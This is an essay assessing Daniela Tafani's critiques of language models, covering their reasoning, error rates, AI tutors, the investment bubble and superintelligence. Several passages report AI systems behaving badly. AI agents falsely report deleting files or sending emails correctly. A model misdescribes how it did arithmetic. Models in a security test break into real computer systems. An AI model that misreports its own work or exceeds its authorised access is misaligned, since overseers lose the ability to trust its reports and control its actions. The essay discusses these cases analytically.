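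The argument continued on the Nexa list in 2026, when one member wrote in the thread *Pappagalli stocastici* that it was absurd to redefine words from human experience, such as "life" or "meaning", just so they can describe algorithms. That is a fair complaint about marketing, but Wittgenstein's idea is much older than language models.

In May 2026, Attardi answered Tafani in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* with evidence from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. His main example was Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the model's internal activity, and it made few mistakes. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also changed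 the activity to match a different position. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with ordinary language. They prompted their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity representing Texas before it produced "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

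These internal models can be poor. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it almost always gave valid directions. But the street map implied by its directions contained streets that don't exist, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers introduced a few detours. In 2025 they reported that a model trained on planetary orbits predicted them well without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

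Attardi accepted that none of this proves understanding in the human sense, which he considers undefined and irrelevant. Tafani had already ended the discussion by then, objecting to his earlier remark that models can now read images and so form their own idea of reality. She called this a profession of faith and wrote that "the religion of Silicon Valley is not mine" (translated). Another member pointed out that the phrase "form their own idea" had caused much of the trouble, and that Attardi could only have meant that the software contains some internal model. That supports Tafani's view that describing software in human terms misleads people, even when an expert does it.

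Attardi and Vetere (2026), in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, objected to a similar position taken in an open letter by other Italian academics. Guido Vetere asked whether people know that the Earth is not flat because they have seen it. Most have learned it from others, largely through texts. One of the letter's promoters replied that a description in words can be enough in mathematics, but that in the rest of science claims are ultimately judged against reality.

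If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, a model trained only on text doesn't have it, and the Othello-GPT experiments don't change that. But Tafani also infers from the definition that such programs can only produce text that looks right, and the experiments are evidence against that inference.

### Reasoning

Tafani cites *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, to support the claim that language generators cannot think. They distinguished formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). The two are partly separate in the human brain. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the models had become very good at the formal part but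 remained patchy at the functional part, which is a weaker verdict than Tafani's "incapable of thinking" (translated). They also suggested that developers might improve the functional part through specialised training or by connecting the model to other software.

To show that language generators don't reason, Tafani cites *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper that was then only days old. In it, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a standard test into templates to produce versions with different names and numbers. A pupil who can solve one version can solve them all, but most models scored lower on the new versions. The researchers then added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five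 small ones. Details like this lowered scores by up to 65%.

The weakness was real in 2024 but varied a lot between models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that writes out long workings before it answers, lost far less accuracy than others and solved about three-quarters of the problems that contained irrelevant details.

A change in training also affects Tafani's *I promessi sposi* example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained further by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. Nobody rated how pleasing the answers were. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and during training it began to recheck and correct its workings. This kind of training favours the words most likely to lead to a correct answer, whether or not people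 like them best.

By the summer of 2025 the claim that the systems don't reason was untenable, at least in any sense that can be tested. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. They worked within the contestants' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

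Tafani also calls the output of language generators "automated plagiarism" (translated), because a program reproduces a training text word for word, without naming the source, when that text is the most probable sequence. Such copying does happen, but it can't explain the Olympiad results, because the organisers set new problems every year.

Someone defending Tafani could say that mathematics is a special case because a program can check every step, as the letter's promoter did. This fits one of her own sources. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, whom she cites for the claim that models cannot correct themselves, also proposed pairing a model with an outside checker that rejects its bad answers. However, a checker can only accept or reject a proof that something else has found.

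The systems have also become hard to call narrow. By 2025, the same chatbot could translate a letter, write a program and solve a geometry problem. Tafani (2025), in *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*, still said that every AI system in use could do only one or a few specific tasks, and only when the inputs were not too different from those it had processed before.

A critic can accept all this and still deny that the systems think. In their 2026 exchange, Attardi said that without a definition that tests could refute, nobody can claim that language models do or don't think. Tafani asked whether she could then claim that the chair, the table and the tablecloth think, and whether the burden of proof wouldn't be on her. She has a point, since people don't need a formal definition to know that tables don't think. But a table can't prove a theorem, and in 2024 she had offered reasoning,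 generalisation and self-correction as signs of what the systems lacked.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, offer a defense of the parrot image that these results don't undermine. They argue that the issue is in what sense language models work and whom they harm, including the workers they displace, rather than whether they work.

### How often the text is wrong

Tafani wrote that "legal assistants" (translated) built on language models were wrong in 58% to 88% of cases. The figures come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen American federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. The chatbots were not legal products and had no documents to search. Tafani also cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues of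 products that search a legal database before answering, but says only that these products are unreliable. Magesh and colleagues found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, which is bad for a tool that lawyers rely on but far below 88%.

Later results are better but still show many errors. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal products with lawyers working without AI on American legal research questions. The software scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. That same month the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists checked about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often a missing or misleading source, and major factual errors in 20%.

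Bender told an audience in 2024 that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, but such a toy could not outscore lawyers at legal research. Her remark makes more sense as a warning that training does not guarantee any particular answer.

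Developers can also reduce the number of false answers without giving a model more knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess partly because the usual tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI reported that on a test of hard factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

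Tafani's strongest practical argument is that the user of an unreliable text has to do all the work of checking it. How much this matters depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run a piece of code, so unreliable output can still save a lot of work. But someone has to read a long report to check a summary of it.

Checking is also hard when software describes its own work. Lindsey and colleagues asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one. They examined its internal computation and found a different method, in which one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

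In 2026 Tafani shared a warning on the Nexa list about false reports from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using other software. It described agents that reported deleting a file that was still there, or sending an email to the right person when the logs showed it had gone to someone else. People use agents to avoid doing such things themselves, and they are unlikely to check the logs.

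## 2024 to 2026: snake oil in schools, the investment bubble and superintelligence

Tafani thinks language generators are too unreliable for most of the jobs that companies sell them for. She argues that investors, companies and governments still spend so much on them because many of those who profit from the technology don't need it to work.

### Why hype pays

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a large profit, usually within three to seven years. In *Omini di burro*, Tafani argues that such a fund needs people to believe in a technology long enough for investors to earn a return, whether or not the technology is useful. She thinks this is why companies presented programs that write plausible stories as programs that understand and reason, and sold them as friends, legal advisers and ways to talk to dead relatives.

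Investors have this motive to exaggerate whether or not the product is good. In her slides of May 2025, Tafani lists Google, Apple and Facebook among the companies that venture capital made possible, and all three had products that worked. Much of the money for AI also comes from outside venture capital. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres largely out of their own profits, and will lose money if customers lose interest once the centres are built.

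Tafani has a second explanation for these large companies. She compares them to landowners who live on rent, and suggests that they may gain even if AI disappoints, because by then their customers will depend on their infrastructure. She quotes an essay published with Harvard's Ash Center, in which David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks ask whether the point of the hype was always to make money and lock customers in before criticism or reality caught up. They admit that nobody may ever be able to answer. This explanation is harder to refute than the one about venture capital, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. A school that moves its records and daily work to one company's servers will find it hard to leave, even if it soon stops using the chatbot that prompted the move.

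Tafani also argues that customers don't always choose AI freely. She cites a study in which the words "artificial intelligence" in a product's description made people less willing to buy it. She says companies respond by adding AI to software people already pay for and then raising the price. The design service Canva, for example, announced increases of up to 300%.

In 2025 Tafani added the "Tinkerbell effect". Her slides for a talk to schools, *Transizione digitale* ("Digital transition"), quote a Futurism essay that compares AI to Tinkerbell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who survives only while the audience believes in her and claps. The essay's opening, reposted by beSpacific as *AI Is Like Tinkerbell*, describes promises that run from more productive workers to a "cyber-god". The essay argues that companies turn stories about the future into money today, so the promises will fade once the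 public stops believing them. A share price could fall this way, since it depends partly on what buyers expect others to pay later, but belief does not affect whether a computer program finds errors in code.

### Paperwork nobody reads

Tafani had already conceded that language generators suit documents that nobody wants to read. *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* explains why there are so many of these documents. Tafani asks why the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 has not arrived. She adopts the anthropologist David Graeber's answer that the richest 1% took much of the gain from rising productivity, and that much of the rest paid for pointless jobs, probably more than a third of all jobs. People in such jobs produce strategic plans and quality reports. Tafani concludes that a language generator can take over this task because the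 task is useless.

She supports this with Weizenbaum's remark that a computer sometimes lets people keep a way of organising things that they would otherwise have had to abandon. An office that can no longer keep up with its own reports might abolish some of them, but with a language generator it can go on producing them all.

Graeber's figure is doubtful. It relied on polls that asked people whether their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. In a large European survey used by Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, only about 5% of workers said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. But Tafani's argument depends only on the existence of useless tasks, which useful jobs can also include.

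She also says that the line between useful and useless work is blurred, so people use the same software where accuracy matters. Lawyers have cited nonexistent cases, and in May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of made-up books. That November, Tafani (2025) applied the argument to science in *AI and the destruction of knowledge*, noting that universities already reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. She said that here, "for once", AI really does automate something, namely the destruction of science through invented data, fake articles and researchers who can no longer think for themselves.

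### AI tutors

In 2024 Tafani noted that McDonald's had ended a trial of automated order-taking at more than 100 restaurants because the system could not reliably take hamburger orders. At the same time, Italian schools were starting trials of AI as a "new tutor for students" (translated). She asked why schools and universities gave in so easily to the sellers of "AI snake oil", which she defined as applications that don't work and in some cases cannot work.

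Her first answer is money. Venture capital investment in educational technology rose from $500 million in 2010 to $20 billion in 2021. She also thinks the main selling point, personalised learning, is old and misleading. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had trained pigeons with rewards, built teaching machines that split a lesson into tiny steps and rewarded each right answer. Tafani cites Audrey Watters, who wrote a history of these machines and points out that such products often give every pupil the same curriculum at a different speed. Tafani adds that a statistical system can only sort pupils into groups and predict that each will behave like the rest of the group. She thinks that if children benefit from an adult's full attention, schools should hire more teachers.

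Narayanan and Kapoor define snake oil in almost the same way, but their 2024 book applies the term chiefly to predictive systems. They consider generative AI immature and often misused, but useful. According to *AI Scams Are the Point*, The New Republic's review of the book, they hold that language models cannot think or understand but do form internal representations of the world. The book opens by imagining that people had only the word "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to spacecraft, which illustrates Narayanan's old complaint about the umbrella term "AI". Tafani's wider use of "snake oil" risks the same confusion, because evidence that software cannot predict which pupils will drop out does not show whether it can explain fractions.

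The reviewer makes the opposite complaint, that Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI works and neglect who controls it. A police force may want a predictive system no matter how inaccurate it is, because the system justifies what the force already does. Tafani is closer to the reviewer here. She argues that governments want AI tutors so that they can spend less on teachers, which would be "automating austerity" (translated).

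Her main evidence that tutors harm learning is *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Tafani calls the chatbot a crutch, as the researchers did. She leaves out a third group, which used a version with hints from teachers and instructions not to give the answer away. Those pupils did 127% better in practice than the pupils without AI, and about as well as them in the exam.

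Three larger randomised trials appeared in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, tested its own Gemini tutor in lessons led by teachers. After eight weeks, mathematics scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher, which Google DeepMind equated to more than a year of typical progress. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Human tutoring, mostly in richer countries, raises scores by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average but costs far more.

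In *One Click Away* (2026), Philip Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university. They found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

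The result from Sierra Leone contradicts the claim that AI tutors cannot work, although Google was testing its own product. It doesn't support replacing teachers, because teachers ran the lessons. The stronger pupils also gained most, so the tutor may widen the gaps that Tafani worries about. The American results are closer to what she predicted. In 1985 an interviewer asked Weizenbaum, whom Tafani quotes, about the role of computers in education, and he replied by asking why her question wasn't about bicycles. He thought people should start from the problem. A child who can't read, for example, may be coming to school hungry. If a school in Tennessee had started from its pupils' problems, it might not have bought a tutor that they ignored.

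### Work and the bubble

Tafani wrote in 2024 that generative AI could neither do a worker's job nor make the worker more productive. She cited a survey by Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, in which 96% of executives expected AI to raise productivity and 77% of the employees who used it said it had lowered their productivity and added to their workload. The survey collected opinions, and some of the employees' complaints were about time spent learning the tools and bosses who now asked for more work, not about the software failing. Upwork also had an interest in the result, since it advised companies to bring in freelancers.

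Her second piece of evidence is a trial commissioned by the Australian financial regulator. Its staff and a language model, Meta's Llama 2, summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that a machine had written some of the summaries gave the people 81% of the available points and the model 47%. Tafani reports that the assessors warned that AI summaries could create extra checking work, and that they sometimes found the original clearer. The test was fair, but it covered only five documents and used a model that was already behind the best ones.

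Tafani also describes Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers took goods and left without paying at a till. Amazon advertised the shops as automatic, but she says they ran on 1,000 workers in India rather than AI. The press reported that those workers checked about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system. On either account, the shops used hidden labour as well as cameras and software. They are a good example of the conjuring trick she described in 2022, but they don't show that the software did nothing.

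There was already evidence against her general claim. In *Generative AI at Work*, first published in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service workers as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained most. But in 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, found the reverse among 16 experienced programmers. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks, and the programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

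That mistake is a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, such as those in *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), where 637 British and American scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that programmers had become faster with AI, but so many refused to work without it that METR could no longer measure the effect properly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, but whether the new code runs doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

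The effect was still hard to find across whole economies at the start of 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is the best support for Tafani's doubts about AI at work, though its results partly reflect older tools and light use.

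In 2024 Tafani expected investors to become disappointed too. She cited the "$600 billion question" of David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia. Cahn started from the $150 billion a year that the chipmaker Nvidia was about to earn from data centres. He doubled it because chips are only about half of a data centre's cost, and doubled it again because the companies that use the chips want a profit margin of 50%. By his estimate, the industry would need $600 billion a year in sales to justify the spending, and it was earning a small fraction of that. Tafani also noted that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had forecast a collapse in 2025 and was already bringing the date forward.

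No collapse came in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI said its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion in December 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom had sought out ChatGPT rather than finding it bundled with another product. But spending rose too. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres, so Cahn's question remained unanswered.

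The expected crash had still not come by June 2026, when Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) presented an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow as an account of what it would take "to pop the bubble". A member of the Nexa list had wondered whether the crash would come in 2026, but thought it too early to say. Tafani, who signed as Daniela, replied without making a forecast. She blamed politicians, the media and universities for letting companies co-opt them. She also recalled withdrawing an article that described AI ethics as a decoy, after a journal asked her to add the positive side. She called such requests "the torment of the pros and cons" (translated). Her refusal is consistent with her politics, but it helps to explain why her account of AI at work omits the assistant that helped customer-service workers.

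A crash might still come, but it would not show that Tafani was right about the technology, because "bubble" describes a price. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom of the 1990s, and people kept buying books from its website.

### Superintelligence and normal technology

Some of the largest promises concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. In *Governi privati*, Tafani argues that billionaires direct public debate towards it, and towards the danger that it will wipe out humanity if its values are not "aligned" with human ones. She says this suggests that only very large companies can be trusted with something so powerful. She thinks such talk also makes AI seem too extraordinary for existing law.

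Her example is Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. She quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who replied that technology companies behave this way, pursuing growth regardless of the damage until they have a monopoly. Following the American judge Louis Brandeis, Tafani says that corporations are the only artificial agents that exist. In her view, the misalignment that does harm today is between the interests of technology monopolies and the public interest, and the remedy is to break up the monopolies.

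Tafani says that AI is "obviously" (translated) a "normal technology", a phrase from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and from adoption. They expect adoption to be slow because people and institutions need time to change, so economic and social transformation would take decades. They think that the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

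Tafani summarised the essay for the Nexa list in May 2025. She highlighted its distinction between capability and reliability. Engineers may call a system capable of booking flights if it succeeds nine times out of ten, but nobody would want it as a travel agent. Stefano (2025), another member, replied that the points seemed almost self-evident, though not after a quick scroll through LinkedIn. Tafani added the word "obviously", and her summary does not explain how broadly Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be transformative too. They also say they cannot be certain and are describing the median outcome, which leaves room for worse ones.

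The evidence so far on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mixed. A product has reached more than a billion people within four years, which is not slow, but most of the executives in Yotzov's survey had not yet seen any effect on productivity, which fits the prediction.

Tafani is right that some companies have found the talk of extinction convenient. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about it. That same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license powerful models, and licences tend to favour companies that can afford lawyers. But a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill to make developers guard against catastrophes.

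Many of the people who warn about the danger also have no stake in the companies, or attack them. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the 2023 warning, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. More than 1,000 people signed within about a week. They didn't all fear extinction, since some want AI to develop faster, but the organisers are very unlikely to be promoting Anthropic. Even if every warning helped the companies, the warnings could still be true, though they would deserve close examination.

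Developers have also reported misaligned conduct in existing systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described models that had gone beyond a security test and broken into real computer systems. It judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly despite evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment in those cases. These incidents are far from human extinction, and Tafani could fairly call them the result of a defective product. The company had also connected the test to the internet by mistake.

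But the company would then have to find out why the product did it. Tafani dismisses much of the research on AI ethics as fantasies about giving morals to "non-existent artificial minds" (translated), and she treats alignment as part of the same diversion. Alignment research doesn't have to assume a mind. A program is misaligned, as the word is used here, if it pursues a task in ways that the people who set the task did not want. If a court held Anthropic liable for the damage, engineers would still have to stop it from happening again.
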